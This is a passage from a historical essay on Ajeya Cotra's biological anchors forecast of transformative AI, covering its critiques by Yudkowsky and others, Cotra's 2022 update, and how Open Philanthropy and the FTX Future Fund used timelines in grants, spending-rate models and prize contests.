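| 2036 | at least 10% | 10–50% | about 2–45% |
| 2060 | 50% | 25–75% | none quoted |
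| 2100 | about 67% | 33–90% | about 60–90% |

Karnofsky was more tolerant than Cotra of people who doubted that transformative AI would come this century, but less tolerant of those who thought it very unlikely by 2036. For example, Cotra's range of acceptable estimates included a 5% chance of transformative AI by 2036, but Karnofsky's did not.

The next table shows how much of this follows from compute. It uses the inputs from the earlier worked example, extended with Cotra's caps on prices, spending and algorithmic gains, and divides the effective compute a developer could afford in each year by the median requirement under each anchor. A value of 1 means a 50% chance that compute is sufficient, if that anchor is right.

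| Anchor | 2036 | 2060 | 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short horizon | 1/2 | 45,000 | 20 million |
| Medium horizon | 1/1,700 | 150 | 70,000 |
| Long horizon | 1/6 million | 1/2 | 200 |
| Evolution | 1/6 billion | 1/220 | 2 |

The table supports the minimum probabilities for late dates well. In 2060 a developer could afford 150 times the medium-horizon requirement and about half the long-horizon one. By 2100 it could afford even the evolution anchor. If the growth in spending were halved, or the estimate of chip prices were wrong by a factor of 100, the short- and medium-horizon requirements would still be affordable well before the end of the century. The table cannot show that abundant compute leads to transformative AI. For that, Karnofsky relied on a judgement that 40 or 80 years is long enough to solve problems of data and training, and a person who doubts that has no reason to accept 25%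 as the minimum for 2060.

The evolution anchor is the weakest support for 2100, because its margin is only a factor of two. Participants in the forum discussion *A concern about the evolutionary anchor of Ajeya Cotra's report* debated how much computation it would take to simulate an environment for the evolving animals, which Cotra's estimate of nervous-system computation leaves out. One comment suggested that optimising the simulation might save six orders of magnitude. A separate reply said that nobody would ever get near the evolution anchor anyway. If the environment added more computation than optimisation saved, the requirement would not be met until after 2100. Karnofsky's bound would mostly hold, since the other anchors have margins of at least a factor of 200, but he would lose his argument that even a sceptic about neural networks should expect success this century.

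Karnofsky's minimum of 10% for 2036 depends on the weights given to the anchors, which Cotra had always presented as judgements. Her model put the probability by that year at 18%, and nearly all of it comes from the short-horizon and lifetime anchors, which she gave a combined weight of 25%. A reader who gave those two anchors 5% instead would end up well below 10%, without disputing any projection about chips or budgets.

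The calculation gave even less support to the maximum of 50%. Karnofsky had three reasons for it. If long-horizon training turned out to be important, there would not be nearly enough compute, as the table shows. Fifteen years might also be too short to assemble the right data and training environments. A completely new approach could make large training runs unnecessary, but he saw no particular reason to expect one so soon. Only the first reason comes from Bio Anchors, and it applies only if long horizons matter. Someone sure of short horizons would have a median of about 2037, almost exactly at his limit. If they also thought, as Kokotajlo did, that a smaller model than Cotra assumed would be enough, they would exceed it. Cotra had told Kokotajlo that her forecasting model could represent most of his view, yet Karnofsky's limit excluded Kokotajlo's median of 2032.

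The bound on late dates was stronger than the bound on early ones. Abundant compute is a reason to doubt late dates whatever method eventually works, but scarce compute is a reason to doubt early dates only if that method needs a lot of it. Karnofsky had already granted that the successful method would probably differ from the one Cotra modelled. He even thought she had understated the case for 2036, because profitable AI could attract investment that sped up further progress. His bound on early dates was a reasonable opinion in 2021, but describing it as "bounding" made it seem better supported than it was.

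### How the forecast spread

In his summary, Karnofsky kept most of Cotra's caveats about uncertainty and included one of the report's charts, but he did not call the work a draft. Other writers varied more in what they kept.

Carlsmith, whose estimate of the brain's computation had gone into Bio Anchors, used its forecast in his 2021 report *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* He multiplied six probabilities to estimate the chance of a catastrophe by 2070. The first, which he put at 65%, was the chance that sufficiently capable, planning AI systems would be feasible by then. He wrote that his views on timing came partly from Open Philanthropy's investigations. He cited the probability of more than 65% that Cotra's model gave for transformative AI by 2070, along with expert surveys and a public forecasting site. He used the model's output without the range that Cotra considered defensible,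 and applied it to a different definition of AI.

In early 2022 the essay *Biological Anchors* referred jokingly to "a small cottage industry" of summaries, and was itself another one. Epoch AI's *Grokking bioanchors* diagrammed the model's structure and noted that the report was still a draft. AGI Safety Fundamentals, an introductory course for people considering work in the field, put Karnofsky's summary on its 2022 reading list. Its students therefore read about the forecast alongside both his list of its weaknesses and his framing of it as the best method available.

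The philosopher William MacAskill brought the comparison between AI and brains to a much larger audience in *What We Owe the Future* (2022), a book on why the far future matters morally. He used it as one reason to take seriously the possibility of AGI within decades, in a chapter on how a society's values might become permanent. His discussion is brief, and the main text leaves out the anchors and their weights. The omission matters little to his argument, which depends on a substantial chance of early AGI rather than a particular median date.

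Our World in Data, a site that presents research through charts, conveyed more of the uncertainty in Cotra's forecast than most accounts did. In a 2023 article on AI timelines, its founder Max Roser set her median of 2050 beside expert surveys and public forecasts. He explained that the date was for transformative AI becoming possible and affordable, and his chart included the most aggressive and most conservative medians she found plausible, 2040 and 2090. He also showed that she had since moved her median ten years earlier.

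Specialists gave the report a similar rank. Wynroe, Atkinson and Sevilla (2023), in *Literature review of transformative artificial intelligence timelines*, wrote that their team at Epoch AI found it the most compelling of the models that reason from the details of AI, and Davidson's the best of those that reason from general historical patterns. They did not necessarily endorse either conclusion. Some readers went further and adopted Cotra's dates as their own. *Revisiting the evolution anchor in the biological anchors report* lists people who "defer to the report" to determine their timelines among those who might find its critique useful.

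## The dispute over how far to trust the report, 2021–2022

Some people who deferred to the report expected others to do the same. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute who had written about advanced AI since the 1990s, met an effective altruist who was puzzled and even offended that Yudkowsky had not moved his own forecast towards Open Philanthropy's. He included the encounter in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines: The Trick That Never Works*, his long December 2021 attack on the report.

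### Yudkowsky's case against biological estimates

The essay is a dialogue in which Yudkowsky argues with imaginary versions of Moravec and Open Philanthropy. He says the date of AGI depends on how much computing power is available, how much researchers know about building minds, and how much computing power they need at each level of knowledge. In his view, forecasters can graph the first, but they have no good measure of the second and know almost nothing about the third, so even a perfect forecast of chip prices cannot give them a date.

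Yudkowsky's main example was Moravec, who estimated in 1988 that the brain performs 10¹³ operations a second and that supercomputers would match it by about 2010. They did so in 2008, but AGI did not follow. Cotra argued that forecasts like Moravec's failed because they left out training. Yudkowsky replied that nobody could have made this correction in 1988, when a chess program searched through possible moves and needed no enormous training run. Training came to require the most computation only after deep learning became dominant. He expected the field to change again, in which case Cotra would also have estimated the wrong quantity.

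He compared computation with energy. The brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody would predict AGI for the year in which engineers could supply a computer with 20 watts. People reject that argument because they know how differently brains and chips use energy. In his view, they accept the same argument about computation only because they don't know how brains use it or how future AI systems would.

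This objection applies to the compute requirement itself, the first part of Cotra's model, so it does not lead to a corrected date. Yudkowsky wanted readers to discard the estimate and thought that widening its error bars or averaging several versions would not help. He suspected that the report's many alternative calculations would make readers trust it more, despite any caveats. He later alleged in *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs* that badly reasoned timelines had controlled funding.

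Yudkowsky also objected to the report's assumption that algorithms improve at a steady rate. If the compute requirement halves every two to three years, methods became about 50 times as efficient between 2006 and 2021. Someone using 2006 methods with 50 times the computing power should then be able to match any AI result of 2021. He found this absurd, because in 2006 researchers could barely train networks more than a few layers deep. A new method can make a task possible that no affordable amount of computation would have achieved before.

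He concluded from this that a compute requirement based on the methods of 2020 should be too high and the forecast too late, because knowledge accumulates and researchers look for methods that need less compute. In Cotra's model, each tenfold reduction in the requirement brings the date forward by about 2.4 years, so a discovery that cut the medium-horizon requirement 1,000-fold would move its date from 2044 to about 2037.

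The imaginary Open Philanthropy then pointed out an inconsistency in Yudkowsky's argument. He also doubted that the route Cotra modelled would work at all, and if it doesn't, her estimate could just as well be too low. Yudkowsky admitted that there was "some justice to that" and separated his claim into two, that the biological estimate told people very little about timing and that his own view of AI implied an earlier date. He declined to name a year, saying only that his behaviour seemed to imply a median well before 2050. His claim that the report erred towards late dates therefore rested on a view he had not turned into a forecast, and readers had no calculation to compare with Cotra's.

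### Karnofsky's reply

Karnofsky answered on 23 December. He thought most of the essay attacked an assumption the report did not make, that developers would build transformative AI the way Cotra had modelled. Cotra had argued that by the time one route became affordable, somebody might plausibly have taken that route or a cheaper one. That reasoning suggested her dates were somewhat late, as Yudkowsky said. But she had also allowed for obstacles other than compute, and on balance treated the result as a rough central estimate.

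The two men therefore agreed that new methods could bring the date forward. They disagreed about whether the route the report modelled would work if nothing better came along. Yudkowsky expected a brain-sized version of GPT-3's architecture to stop improving not far beyond GPT-3's level. Karnofsky thought that something fairly close to that architecture was a strong candidate, especially with decades to improve it. The compute estimate set a loose upper limit on the date only if Karnofsky was right. Neither had much evidence about brain-sized models, since nobody had trained one.

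Karnofsky also doubted that a new paradigm would replace deep learning by 2040. Deep learning had produced most of AI's breakthroughs for nearly a decade, and he suspected that the field had changed methods more often before 2012 because it was making less progress. But he conceded that Bio Anchors offered no argument against expecting early AI for reasons unrelated to the brain. This was a large concession, because it left the report useful mainly to people who had no strong view or who thought AI was far off.

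In the discussion under his reply, Karnofsky said Cotra's work had lengthened his own timelines because it weakened some brain-based arguments for early dates, though it might have shortened other people's. One reader pointed out that the burden of proof changes when the question is what to do about AI, since people who expect it to arrive late can easily put off preparing. Karnofsky agreed. Although his median forecast was about 40 years away, he often acted as though only 10 to 15 years remained, partly because he thought his work would matter most in that case.

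### The thirty-year pattern

Yudkowsky had also cited a half-joking law from the writer Charles Platt, that forecasters always put strong AI 30 years away, as Cotra's median did. He suggested that she had adjustable inputs, such as the rate of algorithmic progress, and had ended up with 30 years because that sounds reasonable in any decade.

Karnofsky answered that people who used the report reached very different dates. His own median was 10 years later than Cotra's, while several people he knew had medians no more than 15 years away. He also defended Moravec's 1988 guess of 2010 to 2020, arguing that if transformative AI arrived around 2060, the guess would have been closer than the common assumption that nothing of the kind was coming, and even closer if Yudkowsky's earlier dates were right.

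Barnett tested the law on a collection of past forecasts. A straight line fitted to all of them implied that a forecast made in 2020 should be more than 30 years out. When he dropped predictions of dates after 2100, which can pull such a line upwards, the median forecast was 25 years away. This real but loose pattern gives some reason to suspect that forecasters choose comfortable inputs, but it doesn't show which input in Cotra's model is faulty or whether the date should be earlier or later.

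### Can compute stand in for new ideas?

The comments on Yudkowsky's essay were mostly critical, according to *Biological Anchors*, Scott Alexander's February 2022 review. In the top-voted comment, the researcher Carl Shulman defended basing a forecast on compute. The computing power used in AI had grown by many orders of magnitude, while the number of people working on it had grown by only a few. He thought hardware explained more of the field's progress, partly because researchers with more computing power can run more experiments and find better algorithms.

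Vanessa Kosoy, an alignment researcher, asked how this could be true when no plausible amount of extra computing power would let an old game-playing program match AlphaGo, the system that beat the best human Go players. Mark Xu suggested that every algorithm has a range within which more compute improves it, and that new algorithms mainly extend the range. Kosoy found the model interesting but saw no reason for very different algorithms to follow the same smooth relation between compute and performance, even if researchers always found a suitable algorithm soon after the compute became available.

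Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who had advised Cotra on the report, offered figures from computer chess. With modern software, a team could have won the 1995 world computer championship on about 50 times less compute than the winner used. Modern hardware would have cut the cost more than 1,000-fold. Hardware therefore looks more important for matching the performance of 1995, but software looks more important for reaching that of 2015, which the old programs could not reach at any realistic scale. The chess data support both sides of the dispute. Compute was the better guide to when an existing level of play would become cheap, but forecasting AGI means predicting when a new level will be reached.

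### Alexander's changed inputs

Alexander found two of Yudkowsky's arguments persuasive: that the brain is a poor guide to how much compute AI will need, and that sudden changes of method are more realistic than steady algorithmic progress. He thought both mainly added uncertainty. He found the claim that Cotra's date was too late harder to defend, because Moravec's date had been too early and the next paradigm might need even more compute than deep learning.

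He also put his own numbers into Cotra's spreadsheet. He dropped the genome anchor and weighted the other five at 20% each. He cut the cap on spending from 1% of GDP to 0.1% and economic growth from 3% to 2%, and assumed the price of compute would halve every 3.5 years instead of every 2.5. He sped up algorithmic progress to a halving every 1.5 years. These changes moved the median from 2052 to about 2065.

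The medium-horizon anchor shows why faster algorithmic progress did little to offset the other changes. Cotra capped the total algorithmic gain for this anchor at 1,000-fold. At Alexander's rate, progress that starts in 2025 reaches the cap in 2040, after which affordable compute grows only through cheaper chips and a larger economy. With all the changes combined, the date is about 2062 instead of 2044. If the faster halving time is the only change, the date moves earlier by less than a year. A critic who thought algorithms were improving much faster than Cotra assumed would also have had to raise the cap to get a much earlier date from this anchor.

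Alexander was uneasy that estimates of the compute requirement differed by 17 orders of magnitude, yet four of the six anchors gave dates within 20 years of 2050. The forecasting site Metaculus had a median of 2052, though its users might have read the report. He thought the agreement could mean that different methods were converging on the truth, or that everyone was adjusting their numbers until the answer sounded sensible. To show how easy such adjustment is, he invented a Victorian scientist who extrapolates the size of ships until they are as big as the Moon and, with a little fudging, also predicts space travel in 2052.

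The review, *Biological Anchors*, became a common substitute for the two works it discussed, Cotra's report and Yudkowsky's essay. A book series collecting the best LessWrong posts included it in the third volume as a shorter replacement for both, so readers of that volume saw the forecast together with the main case against it.

### Attacks on particular assumptions

The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist argued that the model's forecast depended almost entirely on one assumption, that computing would keep getting cheaper in line with Moore's law. If that assumption holds, developers will eventually have enough compute for almost any method, including a simulation of evolution. Alexander recounts the argument in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026).

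If the price of compute stopped falling in 2025 and Cotra's other inputs stayed the same, the short-horizon date would move from 2037 to about 2043, but the median requirements of the medium-horizon, genome, long-horizon and evolution anchors would not be met until after 2100. Only the lifetime and short-horizon anchors, which have a combined weight of 25%, would have their median requirements met before then, so the model's overall median would fall after 2100.

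Alexander replied that every forecast has background assumptions, such as that no meteor will hit the Earth, and that the model was still useful if readers accepted that chip progress would not slow. But a slowdown was much more likely than a meteor, and Cotra herself trusted her price projections only to about 2040. Nostalgebraist also remarked in passing that the forecast of algorithmic progress had little support. In 2026 Alexander considered this remark more important than Nostalgebraist's main argument.

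In *A comment on Ajeya Cotra's draft report on AI timelines*, Barnett questioned how far the report should narrow anyone's range of dates. Cotra's distribution spans slightly more than 20 orders of magnitude of compute. At 1.4 doublings a year, affordable effective compute takes about 47 years to grow by 20 orders of magnitude, and longer once the caps apply. His criticism gave no reason to prefer a median earlier or later than 2050.

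Jennifer Lin's review was among the winners of the 2022 EA Criticism and Red Teaming Contest, which rewarded critical work on effective altruism. Lin doubted that existing architectures would scale to AGI, and argued that researchers did not know how to define a set of architectures that was small enough to search efficiently and included one that would scale. This argument weakens the evolution anchor as an upper limit, because a developer with as much compute as evolution used would still need to know what to search for.

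Cotra's model covers these doubts with a 10% probability that the requirement is higher than any anchor implies. If that probability rises to 25%, which Cotra considered defensible, and the other weights shrink to match, the chance of TAI by 2050 falls from 47% to 39% and the median moves into the 2060s. At 50%, the chance of TAI by 2100 is only 43%. Lin's review therefore supported later dates, while most of the report's critics on LessWrong wanted earlier ones.

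Marius Hobbhahn, who later worked at the AI evaluation group Apollo Research, reworked the model and got earlier dates instead. He said he had collected his disagreements with it before finding out how they changed the dates. The table compares his best-guess inputs with Cotra's original ones.

| Input or result | Cotra, 2020 | Hobbhahn's best guess |
|---|---|---|
| Computation a transformative model uses, relative to the brain | 10 times as much | about a third as much |
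| Compute requirement halves every | 2–3.5 years | 1.3–1.6 years |
| Price of compute halves every | 2.5 years | 2.8 years |
| Weight on the lifetime anchor | 5% | 10% |
| Combined weight on the genome and evolution anchors | 20% | 4% |
| 10% chance of affordable compute by | about 2032 | about 2025 |
| 50% chance by | about 2052 | about 2036 |
| 75% chance by | about 2085 | about 2052 |

Under Cotra's formula, a model about 30 times smaller also needs about 16 times fewer training examples, which cuts the training compute required roughly 500-fold and brings the medium-horizon date forward by about six years. Hobbhahn said his dates, like Cotra's, were for when the compute would be available. He thought engineering and deployment might take up to four more years. His independent view, which allowed for wars, pandemics and other things outside the forecasting model, had a median of 2041.

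He also called the model overconfident because it used one fixed rate for chip prices and another for algorithmic progress. Bergal had raised part of this problem in 2020, and Cotra had agreed. If effective compute grows by 2 doublings a year instead of 1.4, the medium-horizon date moves from 2044 to 2038. At 1 doubling a year it moves to 2051, even before the caps slow growth further. Fixed rates leave out this spread, so the model gives too little probability to both early and late dates. Hobbhahn's version kept the fixed rates, so his median of 2036 came from his other changes. He tried to allow for the missing uncertainty later, when he formed his independent view.

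### Cotra's update of August 2022

In *Two year update on my personal AI timelines* (2022), Cotra revised her 2020 estimates, raising the probability of transformative AI (TAI) by 2036 from 15% to 35% and moving her median from 2050 to about 2040. She put the probability at about 15% by 2030 and 60% by 2050. The increase for 2036 implied that what she had seen and thought about since 2020 was about three times as likely if TAI came by that year as if it did not. She described the change as gradual and expected her numbers to remain volatile.

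Her most important reason was a lower bar for transformative AI. In 2020 she had imagined a model that could do almost everything a remote worker can, especially in science. She now thought that automating most of AI research would be enough, because the resulting systems would speed up work on the rest. If human researchers were ten years away from building an AI scientist and these AI systems made them ten times as fast, they would need only one year.

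This also changed her view of horizon length. She had favoured long horizons because she thought AI would need to learn new skills efficiently. She had seen little evidence that developers could cheaply train this ability, but a system that wrote code and ran machine-learning experiments might not need it. She therefore gave more weight to short horizons and substantial weight to the GPT-N anchor, which was based on language models. Kokotajlo had pressed her on this point since 2020, and she thanked him and Shulman for discussing it.

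Shulman had also persuaded Cotra that her trend lines for spending, chips and algorithms took too little account of the effects of AI on its own development. If early AI products made money, investment in research would grow and progress would speed up, and AI might begin to do some of the research itself. Davidson worked out this idea in more detail. Cotra also found that she had underestimated, by a factor of nearly ten, how much computation a dollar bought in 2020. In her model, that correction alone brings the date forward by a little over two years.

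Cotra responded to doubts about scaling by noting that deep learning had gone two more years without hitting a wall, which made her slightly more confident. She changed the inputs to her framework, and her median moved ten years in the direction Yudkowsky had argued for. But she kept the framework, and none of her main reasons for the change relied on his view that biological estimates were useless.

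The 2022 Chinchilla study of language models, by contrast, implied later dates under Cotra's method. It found that training data should grow in direct proportion to a model's parameters, which is faster than Cotra had assumed. One reader objected that Chinchilla had shown how to train models more efficiently, which should bring AI closer. Another explained that Cotra's method fixes the number of parameters by comparison with the brain, so a model of that size now needed more data. The first reader understood the logic but thought it a poor reason to expect later dates. The exchange revived Yudkowsky's objection in a practical form, since more efficient training could make the biological forecast later.

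Other readers questioned the shape of Cotra's new forecast. Her figures implied that the probability of transformative AI arriving was almost 4% a year between 2036 and 2040, then only 1% a year in the following decade. She replied that AI companies could increase their spending quickly while it was still low, but would find this much harder once training runs cost tens of billions of dollars. One commenter asked about regulation, which the model left out, and wrote that if governments delayed AI by 20 years, every forecast that ignored regulation would look bad in hindsight.

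Cotra acknowledged social pressures on her judgement. Large revisions could make her earlier work look unreasonable, which gave her a reason to update her timelines too slowly. But most people around her expected transformative AI soon, and for two years she had constantly heard that her timelines were too long and hardly ever that they were too short. She suspected that most economists and machine-learning researchers would have told her they were too short.

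Her update was a set of personal probabilities, and people kept arguing about the 2020 model. Hobbhahn published his critique after the update but critiqued the original report because he considered it the "canonical model" of AI timelines, though he was unsure how much weight the approach deserved.

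## Grants, spending pace and research priorities, 2020–2023

Cotra told Filan in 2021 that the important question for Open Philanthropy was whether there was a convincing case for putting the probability of TAI within 10 to 20 years in the tens of percent. The choice between a median of 2040, 2050 or 2065 mattered less to Open Philanthropy than to the people arguing about the model.

### The decision the forecast served

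If there was such a case, Open Philanthropy would put more money into AI relative to other existential risks, and more into existential risks relative to its other causes. It could also make more specific bets. With TAI perhaps 15 years away, funders had a fair chance of already knowing which institutions would build it and what kind of model they would train, so they could fund research on those models and advocacy aimed at those institutions.

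Cotra valued a worked-out case more than a bare admission of ignorance. Someone with no idea when TAI will arrive might also give it a 10% chance within 20 years, but would have no particular institution or method to bet on and little to say to a researcher who doubted that the problem was worth working on. So she wanted the forecast to help persuade people as well as set budgets.

Filan asked what would have followed if Cotra had instead found a plausible story for TAI in 40 to 80 years but none for the next 30. Cotra said this would have changed Open Philanthropy's work more than her actual result did. Slow, broad projects would have become more attractive, such as work with high-school students, long efforts to influence political parties, and teaching the principles of rationality and effective altruism widely enough to take hold over a generation. Open Philanthropy would have talked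 much less about AI and tried to reach people whose children might become AI researchers in 25 or 30 years, instead of the machine learning researchers and doctoral students of 2021.

The report found a plausible case for the shorter dates, though Cotra's own estimate of 15% by 2036 was at the bottom of the range that "tens of percent" could describe. Open Philanthropy was already planning around those dates, so the finding mainly supported its existing strategy. This was useful because the opposite finding would have meant changing that strategy, but the grant record might have looked much the same without the report.

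### Research after the report

Kokotajlo suspected that AI timelines had little effect on what people worked on. In *AMA: Ajeya Cotra, researcher at Open Phil*, he wrote that even if he moved everyone's median forecast from 2050 to 2032, they would still choose projects mainly by how tractable and neglected the problem was and how well it suited them. Cotra thought this might be true of many people, but she expected many others, especially those early in their careers, to change their plans substantially, and thought they should.

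Her own next project fits Kokotajlo's view better. By 2021 she was spending about two thirds of her time working out technical research projects she would be glad to see hundreds of people pursue. One idea was to practise supervising models that already outperform many people at some open-ended task. For example, a language model might have more legal knowledge than most non-lawyers, so researchers could study how non-lawyers can train it to give honest and useful legal advice. Methods that worked might later help people supervise systems whose decisions nobody fully understands.

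When Filan asked how much the report had helped with this work, Cotra said that writing it had helped her learn about machine learning and scaling laws, and meet researchers who could criticise her ideas or take them up. She said the report's content had not been very valuable for this work, and she could not trace her project ideas back to a probability of TAI by some date.

One grant was more closely connected to the report. After Cotra finished the draft, Open Philanthropy began working with a grantee who collected data on algorithmic progress, the input she had spent the least time on. The grantee traced the best known algorithms for a given problem back to about 1950 and, where possible, compared them with a proven limit. For example, sorting a list of N items takes a number of steps that grows as N × log N, and mathematicians have proved that it can't grow more slowly, so any further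 savings must be smaller. Cotra compared the resulting curves with those she had drawn for each anchor. Open Philanthropy later funded Epoch AI, which collects similar data on a larger scale.

### Why the date affects saving

An earlier forecast for TAI can also give a funder reason to spend sooner. Suppose a foundation has $100 million and earns 5% a year after inflation. In 30 years it will have about $432 million, but in 10 years only $163 million. If TAI is 30 years away, waiting could pay for four times as much work. If it is 10 years away, waiting gains much less, and any money still unspent by then will come too late to prevent a disaster. New researchers also need years of training, so money spent just before TAI arrives may achieve little.

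Open Philanthropy approached the same choice by estimating the value of its "last dollar", meaning the good it would do with the final dollar it ever spent. An extra million dollars spent this year ultimately comes out of that last, least valuable spending. A funder that knew the value of its last dollar would therefore make every grant that did more good per dollar, and no others. If TAI arrived early, the funder might never spend some of its money on prevention, so the last dollar would be worth less and the funder should accept more grants now.

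Cotra had made crude, deliberately low estimates of this value before she began the timelines report. In early 2021 she was trying to improve them by asking how much existential risk the last dollar of Open Philanthropy's longtermist money, the part meant to protect the long-term future, could remove. This proved very hard, more because she did not know what the money would buy than because AI timelines were uncertain. She began listing projects worth funding, partly hoping that a long enough list would lead to a better estimate. The research ideas she described to Filan came out of that effort.

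### Models of the spending rate

Cook and Corlouer (2022), in *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work*, tried to calculate the best rate directly. They imagined a single funder who controls all the money meant for AI risk. Each year the funder spends some of it on research into making AGI safe, some on influence over how AGI is developed, and invests the rest. Research and influence together make up the funder's "preparedness". The chance that AGI goes well follows an S-shaped curve, so it rises slowly while preparedness is low, then steeply, then slowly again. The value of a spending plan is the sum, over all future years, of this product:

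Probability that AGI arrives that year × probability that it goes well × discount factor

A program then searches for the plan with the highest total. It has about 40 adjustable inputs. Cook supplied the estimates and admitted to having spent only five minutes on some of them. The most important were:

- **Money:** about $4 billion in 2022, growing by 20% a year at first and 8.5% a year eventually.
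- **Diminishing returns:** doubling a year's research spending produces 23% more research, and doubling influence spending produces 15% more influence.
- **Decay:** influence has a half-life of 2.8 years, while research loses about 3% of its value a year.
- **Competition:** a dollar bought 60% as much influence in 2022 as in 2015, and would eventually buy only 2% as much.
- **Other risks:** a discount of 2% a year for catastrophes that would make the work irrelevant, so success in 2100 counts about a fifth as much as success in 2022.
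- **Difficulty:** if AGI arrived immediately, the chance of success would be 25% in the easy case, 10% in the medium case and 4% in the hard case.

The table gives the best average annual spending rate for 2022–2030, as a share of the funder's capital. The last column shows how much the best plan improves the discounted chance of success, compared with spending 4% a year indefinitely.

| Median date for AGI | Easy | Medium | Hard | Improvement over 4% a year |
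|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 25% | 30% | 35% | 12–39% |
| 2040 | 18% | 12% | 8% | 6–18% |
| 2050 | 15% | 10% | 5–6.5% | 2–12% |

If AGI is likely by 2030, the difficulty of safety is a reason to spend immediately, because the funder otherwise has no chance of reaching the steep part of the curve. If AGI is decades away, difficulty is instead a reason to save until the funder can afford to reach that part.

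Cook and Corlouer estimated that funders were actually spending at most 3% a year of the money they meant for AI risk. Open Philanthropy had about $17.8 billion committed in 2021 and spent $80 million on AI risk. Cook and Corlouer assumed that at least a sixth of the total was meant for AI, so the rate was at most 2.6%. A similar calculation gave 1.9% for the FTX Future Fund, a new charity backed by the cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried. These rates depend on a guess about how the funders would eventually divide their money. If Open Philanthropy meant only a tenth of its assets for AI, its rate was 4.5%.

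The recommendation to spend faster held for both of Cotra's medians, 2040 and 2050, because the best rate was above 3% in each case, whatever the difficulty. With a median of 2050, though, a funder that kept spending 4% lost little, and almost nothing in the hard case. Cook and Corlouer cited Cotra for the claim that AGI was reasonably likely within decades, but did not use her distribution in the model. They chose round dates and gave Metaculus's median of 2040 as a reference point. Cook later found that moving ten percentage points of belief between a short and a medium timeline barely changed the best plan.

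Michael Dickens, who also wrote about when philanthropists should give, had built a simpler model that produced much lower spending rates. In it, a funder decides once a decade how much to spend on safety research. With a median date around 2050, the spending rate peaked at about 3% a year. With a median ten years away, it was 5% in the first decade. With a median a century away, it was zero for the first 50 years and about 1% after that.

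The largest difference between the models is the value of money after AGI arrives. Dickens assumed that if AGI turned out safe, the funder could still do good with any money left, so even successful safety spending had a cost. In an earlier version of his model, leftover money had no value, and the funder spent much more each decade, in some cases everything. Cook and Corlouer maximised only the chance of success, which makes unspent money worthless once AGI arrives. They also assumed that influence becomes more expensive every year, which favours spending sooner. Their funder's capital grew by 20% a year at first, so it could spend 12% and still get richer, whereas Dickens assumed ordinary investment returns.

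The growth assumption soon looked too optimistic. Cook and Corlouer had based it on a rise in the effective altruism movement's money from $10 billion in 2015 to $32.3 billion in 2022, of which $17 billion was Bankman-Fried's. His exchange, FTX, went bankrupt the month after they published. Excluding his fortune, the movement's money had grown by only about 6% a year. Cook and Corlouer had also tested slower growth and found that it lowered the best spending rate, which still remained above the actual rate.

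At the end of November, Cook added a version that treated nearly all the inputs as uncertain. The best constant spending rate was 4–6% a year. If the rate could change once, in 2030, the best plan was to spend about 8% a year before then and 6% afterwards. This version is a better guide than the table, because a funder has to choose a rate without knowing how difficult safety is or when AGI will come. It still supported faster spending, but by a few percentage points instead of a factor of ten.

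### Prizes for changing funders' minds

In September 2022, before the FTX Future Fund collapsed, Nick Beckstead, who worked there, announced a competition that would pay people who could change the fund's forecasts. He wrote that the fund's interest in AI rested on difficult judgements that outsiders had not examined closely enough, and that better answers could change how it allocated hundreds of millions of dollars. He defined AGI as AI that could replace human labour in any job for $25 an hour or less, or AI with comparably large effects. The probabilities in the table were his own.

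| Statement | Beckstead's probability | $500,000 for moving it to | $1.5 million for moving it |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGI by the start of 2043 | 20% | 10% or 45% | below 3% or above 75% |
| AGI by the start of 2100 | 60% | 30% | no prize |
| Catastrophe from loss of control, if AGI arrives by 2070 | 15% | 7% or 35% | below 3% or above 75% |

Smaller prizes, starting at $15,000, would go to other useful entries. The fund also offered $200,000 for a new standard reference on any of the questions, and Beckstead named Cotra's 2020 report among the past works that would have won this prize. As a check on the fund's own judges, a panel of superforecasters, people with excellent records at predicting nearer-term events, could award further prizes.

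Beckstead had nevertheless reached his dates mostly by other means. He started from a prior like Davidson's and spread his probability fairly evenly across the century, with more of it in the earlier decades. He gave equal weight to every order of magnitude of compute that AGI might need, from the brain's computation to a few orders of magnitude below evolution's. He noted that Cotra had studied this question much more deeply and come to a similar conclusion. Her report therefore supported a view he already held, much as it had supported existing views at Open Philanthropy.

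The two funders had different timelines. A funder could know the biological anchors report well, call it a standard reference and still expect AGI considerably later than its author did. Cotra's 2020 model implies a probability of roughly one third by 2043, compared with Beckstead's 20%. Her August 2022 update, which gave a 50% chance by about 2040, was already above the 45% threshold for a $500,000 prize. Only work published after the prize was announced could win, and Beckstead had seen her new numbers but not adopted them.

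When FTX collapsed in November 2022, Beckstead and the rest of the fund's team resigned, and he wrote that the fund was very unlikely to pay any prizes. Open Philanthropy opened a much smaller competition in March 2023, asking for new considerations about the timeline to transformative AI and the risk of catastrophe. In *Announcing the Winners of the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest*, Jason Schukraft named the winners, chosen from 135 entries. The six winning essays shared $225,000, according to *AI Worldviews Contest Winners* (2023), a grant record from Good Ventures, Open Philanthropy's main funder.

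| Prize | Winner | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| $50,000 | Basil Halperin, Zachary Mazlish and Trevor Chow | Financial markets do not expect advanced AI within 30 years |
| $50,000 | Quintin Pope | Evolution is no evidence that AI's abilities will suddenly outrun its alignment |
| $37,500 | David Wheaton | AI that hides its real goals during training is less than 1% likely by default |
| $37,500 | Zach Freitas-Groff | Estimating the chance of an AI takeover from comparable past cases |
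| $25,000 | Michael Cohen | AI that learns by imitating people is probably safe |
| $25,000 | Alex Bates | How uncertainty about the inputs affects forecasts of AI risk |

The essay by Halperin and his co-authors was the only one mainly about dates, and it argued for later ones. Cotra had raised the same issue with Filan in 2021. Some of her friends had put more of their savings into AI and chip companies, and she wondered whether people in her circle believed in transformative AI more than investors did. She thought the answer was unclear for a date 30 years away.

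Pope, Wheaton and Cohen argued that AI was less dangerous. The judges did not agree with every conclusion they rewarded, and sometimes liked an essay because it clearly stated a view they rejected. Open Philanthropy also gave the Forecasting Research Institute $75,000, more than any of the contest prizes, for a 2022 tournament on existential risks. Schukraft called the tournament's results the best recent challenge to Open Philanthropy's view of AI. These awards show that Open Philanthropy was willing to pay for arguments that AI risk was less urgent, but the announcement reports no change in anyone's probability estimates or in the budget.

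### What Open Philanthropy spent

The published totals for AI have gaps, and their scope changes.

| Year | All grants | Grants for AI | What the AI figure covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | about $400 million | $80 million | AI risk, as counted by Cook and Corlouer |
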